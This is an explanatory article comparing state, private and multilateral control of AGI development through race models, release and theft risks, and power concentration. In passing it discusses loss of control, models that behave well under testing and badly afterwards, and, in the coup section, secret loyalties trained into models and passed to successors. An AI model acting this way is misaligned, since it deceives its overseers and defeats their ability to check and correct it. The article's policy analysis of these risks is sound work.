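# Government Control, Distributed Development or Joint Governance of AGI

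## The forms of control being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that humans can do. Definitions vary, and some set a much higher bar. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The organisations closest to building either are companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and a group of private and partly private laboratories in China. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable models of its time.

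Some people want one national government to control AGI development. Others would leave it to many private or independent developers, under few binding rules. A third group wants several governments to share control, perhaps with companies, researchers and civil society. Much of the disagreement is real, but some of it arises because people use "government control" to mean very different things.

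### Building AGI and regulating those who build it

A government that builds AGI pays for the computers, directs the researchers and ends up with the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A government that regulates AGI tells companies what to test or what not to release, checks what they report, and fines or stops those that disobey. It doesn't pay for the computers, direct the researchers or hold the weights.

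A government can fail in different ways as a regulator and as a builder. A regulator may lack the staff to understand what a company shows it, or may grow too friendly with the companies. A government building AGI has a rival and a deadline, as a company does, but it also has an army and the legal power to keep its work secret, so a legislature, a court or some independent inspector has to check it. Because of these differences, evidence about one role transfers badly to the other. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, is some evidence that a government can build a new technology fast, but it is very little evidence about whether the same government would supervise private companies well.

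In practice, a government can hold several of these roles at once. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day process in which American frontier developers give federal agencies access to new models before release, and it ruled out compulsory licences. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, this makes the federal government an evaluator and early user of the models, but not their owner or operator. An agency that tests a model's hacking ability may be assessing the risk it poses or considering whether to use it.

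### Five arrangements

Most proposals fall somewhere among five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who owns the model weights | Who can stop a training run | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned private development | The developer, or anyone at all if it publishes the weights | The developer alone | Whomever the developer chooses |
| Regulated private development | The developer | The developer, and a regulator or court within legal limits | Customers, subject to legal restrictions; inspectors for testing |
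| Soft nationalisation | The developer, on paper | The developer, and the government through orders, contracts or control of chips | The government early or first, then customers it tolerates |
| Single state project | The state, or contractors holding them on its behalf | The government, in practice usually its executive branch | State agencies, then whomever the government admits |
| Multilateral project | The member states together, or a body they set up | The joint body under its voting rules, and perhaps the host country by force | Members, and outsiders on agreed terms |

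A single state project is one AGI project run or directly controlled by one national government, with rival projects in that country merged or barred. It may not require nationalisation, the transfer of a company's ownership or full control to the state. The Defense Production Act, an American law of 1950, lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains that if the government used the Act to corner the necessary computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the effect would be close to a ban. The companies would still belong to their shareholders.

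In distributed development, many independent actors develop AGI. This includes private development both with and without binding rules. The most extreme form of distributed development is the release of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Once a model is released, nobody can recall the copies, and the power to stop a training run is much less effective because anyone with a copy can keep training it.

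### The levers of soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation, a slightly loose term, means that the state directs private developers without fully owning them. Requiring a company to report its test results is ordinary regulation, and banks and drug makers face far stricter rules. The word "nationalisation" begins to fit when the state decides what a company builds, for whom, or in what order. But the lighter controls tend to come first, and they make the heavier ones easier to impose.

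The lightest form of control is government access to information. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models tell the government about their safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A government can also ask to see a model before its public release. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the administration's voluntary review of the company's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Such reviews may not be fully voluntary in practice. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives believe that officials now expect early access.

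The next form of control is permission. A government might require approval before a large training run or a release, or restrict a dangerous model to vetted users. A general licence with published criteria is still regulation, but when officials decide case by case, citing national security and explaining little, the company loses much of its control over its own product.

Contracts work differently, because the state acts as a customer. A big customer can pay for the capabilities it wants, set terms of use, and threaten to take its money elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports that OpenAI signed with the Pentagon hours after the Department of War had blacklisted Anthropic, which wanted guarantees against the use of its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A contract can also carry a priority rating. Under a "DX" rating,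 the higher of two grades in American defence procurement, suppliers must fill the rated order ahead of all others. If a government-backed project ordered AI chips under this rating, it would get them first, and the delay may be as bad as a prohibition for competing companies.

Export controls affect developers by limiting what their suppliers may sell them and which customers they may serve. The familiar controls limit which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, and a government can extend them to computing time rented abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such rentals on 16 November 2026, after Chinese developers had used overseas data centres to rent chips they could not buy. Similar controls on model weights or foreign users would determine where an American company may sell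 its models.

Governments can also exert control through a company's staff. Security clearances let the state vet researchers and exclude those it distrusts, and classification lets it forbid them to publish or to discuss their work with outsiders. A laboratory whose key staff all hold clearances and work in a guarded building is private only in a limited sense, even if no official ever gives it an order. The state can also ask for seats on a company's board, or buy shares, as the US government has done with the chipmaker Intel. The most extreme of these measures are emergency powers, which let a government direct a company's capacity for as long as the emergency lasts.

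China has most of these tools already and needs fewer new laws to use them. Beijing can work through party channels, data rules, compulsory model registration, the allocation of computing power and partnerships with state-owned firms. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and says Beijing might go no further because a seized laboratory could lose its best engineers and fall behind. The same worry applies in Washington, along with the problem of compensating shareholders.

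### Why development is never wholly ungoverned

Ungoverned development means development under no binding rules specific to frontier AI, so that restraint is voluntary. Other laws still apply. People injured by a product can sue its maker, and export controls bind chipmakers. Most developers also depend on contracts with cloud companies, investors and large customers, any of whom can attach conditions. General regulators also scrutinize AI companies. According to the blog post *Incumbent Advantage*, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, disclosed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they disclose incidents and contain their systems.

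Existing rules offer limited protection. Liability law mostly acts after the harm, which helps little if the harm is very large, and export rules do not require a model to be safe. But because every large developer in America and China is already subject to some government rules, the remaining choice is which rules to add and whether the state should go beyond rules.

### How the question arose

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up a government AGI project, the idea had circulated in Silicon Valley for years before it reached a wider public in June 2024 through *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to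 appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site, and a coalition of democracies to form around the effort.

Aschenbrenner thought literal nationalisation was possible but did not expect it. He thought the government's relationship with the laboratories would more likely resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or take the form of a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies. That puts his forecast somewhere between soft nationalisation and a single state project. He was predicting how frightened governments would act, but he also argued that no other option was sane.

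Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputed the inevitability of such a project, arguing that electricity, steel and computing all matter enormously to armies but stayed mostly in private hands, with the government as a customer.

the example of steel cuts both ways. The mills stayed private, but the Defense Production Act let Washington put its own orders first. The disagreement comes down to whether AGI will resemble a general industrial input or a weapon, and Aschenbrenner's case needs it to look like a weapon early on.

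In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024). Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China, and the Commission has no power to enact its recommendations. Its members approved the 2024 report unanimously (Cleveland, 2024, *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*). The Commission described AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most authors call superintelligence.

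The proposal's details were more modest than its name. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a DX rating for the things they need. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, confirmed in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the programme would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. The recommendation does not specify the two things one would most want to know, which are who would own the weights and who could halt a training run.

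The Commission's next list, USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025), opened with a proposal for a single agency to handle export controls and sanctions. Its November 2026 report concentrated on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Aschenbrenner was right that national security officials would move closer to the laboratories. The merger and the trillions from Congress that he predicted have not come, although his timeline has two years left.

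Altman revived the question in early 2026, during a public Q&A about OpenAI's Pentagon contract. He said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, Futurism reported. He offered no plan for such a project. He also called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), so he was not endorsing government control unconditionally.

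The US government has since taken a different approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues report that the bill under revision there would add incident reporting and audits. These measures are for regulating builders, but the argument over a state project continues. Adam Thierer attacked government control and ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Gibbons (2026) argued in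 *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy.

### Five outcomes to judge them by

An arrangement can do well on one count and badly on another, so it helps to keep five outcomes apart.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its overseers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. The risk depends largely on whether the people running a project can pause when a model behaves strangely. Racing, which means cutting safety work to reach a capability before a rival does, makes pausing harder for companies and governments alike.

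Misuse of stolen or released models is a separate danger because it can occur even when the AI does exactly what its user wants. A thief might use a stolen model to break into computer networks or get help with a biological weapon. The risk depends on how many places hold the weights, how well they are guarded, and how free any one developer is to publish them.

Power concentration means a small group gaining control that others can no longer check or reverse. The group could be a company's executives or a president's staff. Keeping an AGI's weights in one guarded building may help prevent theft, but it also leaves very few people controlling access to them.

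Conflict between states could begin with espionage, the sabotage of a data centre, or one government's fear that another is about to gain a permanent military lead. Other governments may see a project as a threat even if its owners regard it as defensive.

Finally, the forms of control may differ in how widely they share AGI's benefits. AGI could produce enormous wealth and new medicines while most of the world has no claim on either. A company will tend to serve those who can pay, and a national government will tend to serve some or all of its own citizens. A multilateral project could offer outsiders more, but only if its members agree on the terms and keep to them.

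## Racing, unilateral release and theft as reasons for a single project

The case for having fewer AGI developers mostly concerns loss of control and the misuse of stolen or released models. Each additional developer is another rival to race against, another group that might release something dangerous, and another set of computers a spy could break into. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being malicious or on governments being especially wise, and the latter is a large part of its appeal.

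Most of the argument, though, concerns the number of developers and has little bearing on who should own them. A merger of two companies would reduce the number of racers just as a state takeover of both would. The state is essential for barring new companies from entering, and perhaps for guarding against theft by foreign intelligence services.

### A race with two teams, then with five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a small model that much later work on AI races starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. Each also picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability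 s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. With e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters. If µ is large, the teams' capabilities are usually far apart and a team can't gain much by skimping on safety. If µ is near zero, the teams are nearly equal and whoever takes the most risk wins.

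Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, and suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is plausible because a laboratory knows its staff and budget but may have little idea how hard AGI is to build. Suppose both teams choose s = 0.5. If one of them cuts its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning is worth 0.5 to that team, because its AI will work half the time and a rival's success is worth nothing to it, so the expected gain is 0.005. But the cut also makes disaster one point more likely in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. Neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

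With three more teams, the gain from a one-point cut at s = 0.5 is still 0.005, but each team now wins only one time in five, so it loses only 0.002 by cutting. Every team keeps cutting until s = 0.2, where the gain and loss are equal again and the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, n teams settle at s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut safety to stay in contention. If every team knows every other's, the leader bases its safety level on its margin over the runner-up. With e = 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. The table gives the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas, first for the case above and then for a race in which skill matters more and the teams dislike each other less.

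| What each team knows | Two teams (µ = 1, e = 1) | Five teams (µ = 1, e = 1) | Two teams (µ = 5, e = 0.5) | Five teams (µ = 5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams make the race safer in one row of the table, where teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Still, Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging groups to merge was usually the most helpful way to change the number of teams.

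The model is good evidence about how adding competitors affects incentives, but it is no evidence that a monopolist would be careful. A lone team in the model would choose total safety and have zero chance of causing a disaster, because the model assumes that competition is the only reason anyone cuts corners and that a team willing to go slowly can always achieve total safety. Real projects also cut corners to meet a budget or a political deadline, and nobody yet knows how to achieve total safety, however slowly they work.

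### What later race models changed

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objected to two assumptions of the 2013 model. In that model, the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery and colleagues let luck affect the outcome of a two-team race, much of the danger from sharing information disappeared. Teams that learn they are far apart can take more care over safety, while teams that learn they are close cut corners. The second effect is larger only when a tiny lead almost guarantees a win. Otherwise, letting teams see each other's capabilities often lowers the risk.

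Their other change strengthens the case for fewer developers. If systems built by the losing teams can also do damage, the race becomes more dangerous, partly because the teams furthest behind take the least care and partly because each team relies on the others' precautions. This assumption seems closer to reality, since a company in fourth place can still train a model that escapes its control.

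*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can each race, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At levels in between, either can happen. Secrecy, which looked safe in 2013, makes restraint harder here, because a firm that cheats can hide what it has built and gain a longer lead before its rival responds.

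A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three-way pattern. Players are either always safe or always unsafe, and unsafe players lose everything with some probability. When that probability is below about 52%, the only equilibrium is for everyone to be unsafe, and above about 92% it is for everyone to be safe. This isn't very reassuring, because self-interest starts to permit caution only when unsafe players are more likely than not to lose everything. The exact thresholds depend on the game's prizes.

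*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a threshold number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra computing power adds to the danger when the number of firms is above the threshold, but when it is below, firms with plenty of resources have enough for both speed and safety.

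*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between laboratories during the period when AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each laboratory divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them, while early arrival improves a laboratory's odds of winning the market. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model to it, so the percentages are little guide to the actual risk. The finding that risk rises with more racing laboratories is more informative, and it agrees with most earlier work.

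### Competition in safety, and rules that slow everyone

Competition can also push developers towards safety. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson point out that rival companies have reasons to expose flaws in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Companies may also build safer products, to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference.

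That last condition matters a great deal. Customers notice when an AI agent deletes their files, but they can't easily detect a model that behaves well when tested and badly afterwards. Competition for customers therefore probably helps most with visible, everyday failures and least with loss of control. Scrutiny by rivals is more promising for hidden faults, since a competing laboratory has the expertise to find them and a motive to tell people. A single project would give up that scrutiny. It might not even end racing, because teams inside it could race one another for resources or credit.

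The stronger reply is that a government can slow every developer at once without merging any of them. In Gan's model, a rule that makes every laboratory devote the same share of its computing power to capability research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The formula for a single laboratory's incentives is the same as the formula for many laboratories under this rule. So if racing is the only concern, a merger achieves nothing that a binding rule wouldn't. A merger may be easier to enforce, though, because a company under the rule gains by secretly speeding up, while a merged project has no domestic rivals to get ahead of.

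Reducing the chance of catastrophe to 6% requires the laboratories to cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 0.06% and extend the transition from 18 months to 69. It's hard to imagine a government holding to that for nearly six years. A rule that can delay the transition by at most twelve months still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also does little. When every laboratory must raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, they move more of the remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged.

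One company achieves little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is 57%. This is a decent argument for compulsion of some kind, but it supports a regulator as much as a national project.

A middle option is to have a cautious public developer work alongside private ones, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find can improve matters in some settings. The public project would put safety before speed, and private firms would have less reason to hurry. This extra competitor can help because it isn't trying to win at any cost, although most of the models above treat adding a competitor as harmful.

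### One release is enough

Suppose several laboratories have each trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and each must decide whether to publish the weights. All are careful and want what is best for the world, but each may misjudge the danger. If they decide separately, the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

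If each of n developers has a probability p of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release, and their errors are independent, then all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, that chance rises from 5% for one developer to 23% for five and 64% for twenty, even though each developer is just as careful.

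Independence is a strong assumption, because frontier laboratories hire from the same pool of researchers, run similar tests and read the same papers. If their judgements were perfectly correlated, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release would stay at 5% however many laboratories there were. The actual correlation must lie somewhere in between. If the developers all shared one judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance of a release would fall from 23% to 14% with five developers and from 64% to 35% with twenty, so the curse would be weaker but still present.

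Correlation among developers also has drawbacks. When they share a blind spot, none of them will spot the danger and warn the others. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that the rewards for going first can tempt firms to deploy too early, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike. But firms sometimes wait too long because they want to learn from a rival's deployment first.

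The formula also favours one developer only if that developer's own p is reasonably low. A single project that wrongly released dangerous models 25% of the time would be worse than five developers that each did so 5% of the time. The formula doesn't show whether a single project's p would be high or low. It could be 25% if the project was secretive and had no rivals or outside researchers to correct it, or well below 5% if it had the time and staff to check models properly.

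Requiring a regulator to approve each release can substantially reduce the risk. Suppose the regulator and the companies each miss a dangerous model 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 0.25% of the time. The chance that at least one of twenty developers releases a dangerous model is then about 5%, the same as for a single developer that nobody checks. However, a regulator that relied on the companies' own test results would tend to repeat their mistakes, and the benefit would shrink towards nothing. The regulator would also have to act before release, since nobody can recall published weights, although a company can withdraw a model that stays on its own servers.

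### What a thief can attack

The risk of theft also seems to rise with the number of projects. A spy who wants the weights of a frontier model needs to break into only one of the projects that have a model close to the best. The more such projects there are, the more likely it is that at least one has weak security.

Forethought distinguishes two kinds of attack surface, the points where an attacker can get in. One kind grows with the number of projects. Five companies have five security systems, any of which may fail, and they may have more models to guard in total. The other kind grows with overall size, such as the number of employees someone could bribe or buildings someone could enter. Merging the five companies into one removes four security systems, but the same engineers still have access. If the government then doubles the staff to beat China, the merged project could have a larger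 attack surface than the five companies did.

A single project would be richer than any one company, and it would probably receive the best protection the government has. Companies' own security has been poor by comparison. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put the leading companies at level two or three in 2025, and thought no quick fix would raise them to level four or five within a few months.

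The government may not need to own the laboratories to protect them. It could offer the same help to several companies, or set a demanding security standard and leave them to meet it, which they might well do with so much money at stake. Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which Aschenbrenner himself uses as a comparison, both hold military secrets under the same government's rules. Better security technology would also help by making strong protection cheap enough for several projects.

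A state could probably provide the tools and standards to secure five projects as well as one, because a secure chip design or a method of vetting staff works as well at the fifth site as at the first. Staffing would be harder, because each site needs its own guards and investigators, and a government with a limited number of good ones would have to spread them thinner. Whether it could secure all five equally well may depend on how much time it has. Over several years it could train more people, but if it had only six months, it would do better to pick one or two sites.

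A single project would also be a more attractive target. A foreign intelligence service that would otherwise split its efforts among five companies could direct them all at one, and it might start earlier, before the defences were ready. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to protect better against criminals and smaller states than against China. Weaker attackers may be unable to steal from a merged project, but China is among the most capable and would have a stronger reason to try. That seems right, and it is a problem for advocates of a national project, who are mostly concerned about China.

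A rival can also steal a model's capabilities without taking its weights. With ordinary customer access, it can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. A single project that sold nothing to the public would close that route, but only by denying everyone else the use of the model.

### How rivals abroad would respond

Merging one country's laboratories ends the race between them but may intensify the race with another country. The optimistic view is that a merged American project would pool the country's computing power, pull further ahead of China, and then spend some of its lead on a pause when the models became dangerous. Forethought doubts this for several reasons. China might centralise too, and do so faster. A large government project could be slow and less inventive. China might try to hold the American project back, for example by blockading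 Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would be hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises held by those who want to race. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed opponent, and states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that if both premises are true, China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete.

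They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger while racing. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be nobody to race against. The United States might conceal its progress, which is hard when data centres are so large and use so much power. Or China might believe that it could still win, which requires a race so close that neither side has time for caution. This last condition weakens the hope of using a lead to work on safety, because a lead long enough to allow a pause is also long enough to invite an attack. Tight security has a similar drawback, since stopping China from keeping pace by theft gives it more reason to use force, and a single project gives it one convenient target.

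The premises also make loss of control more likely. AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to produce such a decisive advantage, leaving very little time to work out how to control it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control.

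Advocates of racing can reply that all this is regrettable but unavoidable. They see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think it is instead a trust dilemma, in which each state most prefers that nobody races and wants to race only if it expects the other to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same ordering of outcomes from a different starting point. The table gives one state's payoff in each outcome.

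| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma, in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Trust dilemma, in Katzke and Futerman | Trust dilemma, in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from the first column to the last in three steps. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it could end in catastrophe in several separate ways, including nuclear war, misuse and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Aligning AI with its developers' intentions would address only some of these. Racing also weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and a test that reveals danger is of little use if nobody is willing to stop.

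Next, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a state may need a very long lead to dominate its rivals, and theft or sabotage could shorten that lead. Racing alone and mutual restraint now have the same value. The ordering becomes a trust dilemma only at the third step, when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because of the possible benefits of cooperation. A reader who doubts that the United States and China would cooperate on much can accept the first two steps and reject the third.

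In a trust dilemma, how much a state needs to trust its rival before holding back depends on the size of the payoffs. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers, the threshold is 33%, although they warn against reading much into anything except the order of the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states' inspections of each other's data centres could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

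This conclusion is too optimistic. Katzke and Futerman's table gives holding back alone a payoff of 0 and a mutual race a payoff of 1, so being left behind is only slightly worse than racing. But they also assume that the loser of a race is at the winner's mercy. If holding back alone is worth −10, a state needs to be 58% confident that its rival will hold back too, and at −100 it needs to be 93% confident. If a mutual race would probably kill everyone, its payoff should also be lower, which reduces the confidence required. The result therefore depends on whether leaders fear the technology more than they fear each other. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, will go ahead if it cares only about survival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the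 fear of losing as a variable, giving a country that loses a race safely a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the American research institute RAND, reach a gloomier conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects risks. If the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste, both accelerate, even when they would be better off agreeing not to. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation is more stable. The two papers disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether AGI will be built. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two countries will build it, so if one slows down, the other is more likely to get there first.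 In *The Manhattan Trap*, both countries can refrain, in which case nobody builds superintelligence. People who think someone will build it regardless should find RAND's model more convincing.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that a state cannot realistically be certain its rival will race, and that starting to race makes the rival more likely to follow. It takes no position on what a state should do if it did have that certainty. Its evidence in 2025 that no true race had begun included modest government spending on frontier AI and the free movement of researchers between laboratories and countries. A national project would visibly change both.

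A government could, in principle, merge its laboratories in order to develop AGI more slowly, and foreign inspectors would find one project easier to monitor than five. But the other government would have to believe that caution was the purpose, and it could read public documents such as the US-China Commission's 2024 proposal, which openly called for a race.

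## How a single state project could concentrate power

If a government merged its country's AI laboratories, even purely out of caution, it would control the country's only AGI project. Whoever directed the project would have a capability that no court, legislature, company or opposition party could match. This is the main reason to think that government control could turn out worse than looser arrangements. The risk exists even if the government has good intentions at the start, because the project might outlast several elections and its later directors may have different aims.

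### How a merger removes checks

Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, describe several ways that merging projects concentrates power. The simplest is that the merged project has more computing power, money and talent than any one company had. The others involve the loss of constraints that existed when the projects were separate.

Merging rival laboratories into a single project would end their scrutiny of each other, which can expose abuses of power as well as unsafe models. The people best able to recognise misconduct would all work for the project. Independent researchers would struggle to check its system because it would be far ahead of any model they had used.

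A merger also removes the commercial reason to share access. Competing companies have to sell good models soon, cheaply and widely, or lose customers to rivals that do. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, thinks this pressure is intense. In remarks reproduced by the software blogger Willison (2026), Ball argues that laboratories have only a few months to earn good money from a new model before competitors catch up, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred government-approved companies. A tax-funded project could build them for that few customers. Losing access would matter for oversight as well as for business, because a newspaper or a congressional committee with an old model would struggle to investigate a government with a new one.

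But this commercial check is already weaker than it looks, because a company can use its best model internally for as long as it likes before selling it. In a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball expected companies to make more and more of their most consequential decisions before any public release, including decisions about AI that improves itself.

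A single project would probably also have closer ties to the head of government. Any AGI developer will have to work with the state, but a president would have less attention for each of five companies than for one national project. Closer ties would give the project resources beyond AI, perhaps including intelligence files and legal powers, and would leave the country with fewer independent centres of power.

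Secrecy would make this concentration of power harder to see. A national project would classify its work to protect it from foreign spies, but classification would also hide the work from the public and from most of the researchers who might object.

### Coups with few conspirators

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to process orders and engineers to keep systems running. Any of these people can refuse, stall or call a journalist. Once AI can do their work, a leader no longer needs their cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses on this change and identifies three dangers.

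One way a single state project could concentrate power is through AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader. If a government replaces officials with AI systems that follow the chain of command to the top, those systems may carry out orders that human officials would have resisted. This requires no tampering, and it could look like an ordinary design choice because most employers want staff who follow the boss's instructions.

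Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, so that it serves one person or faction while appearing neutral in tests. If that model then helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the armed forces might eventually adopt one. Hadshar and Davidson think a secret loyalty would probably be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent experts could discover it.

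The third danger is exclusive access, where a few people have capabilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy that nobody else can use. A company in a competitive market would find it costly to keep such capabilities to itself for long, but a single project would have no commercial reason to let others use them.

Possible defences include training models to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and sharing strong capabilities among several institutions. A state project could adopt all of these, but its own leaders would have to agree to them.

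Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the case for worrying about one rests on reasoning about how it could happen. The case is weaker while armies still consist mostly of people. It is strongest for a project that automates its own research and supplies AI to the armed forces, and a national AGI project would probably do both.

### When three projects are safer than one

The number of projects can affect the risk of a takeover. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of capture, meaning that a small group gains control of it and tries to use it to take over the country. If there is only one project, and capturing it is enough to succeed, the chance of a takeover is 5%.

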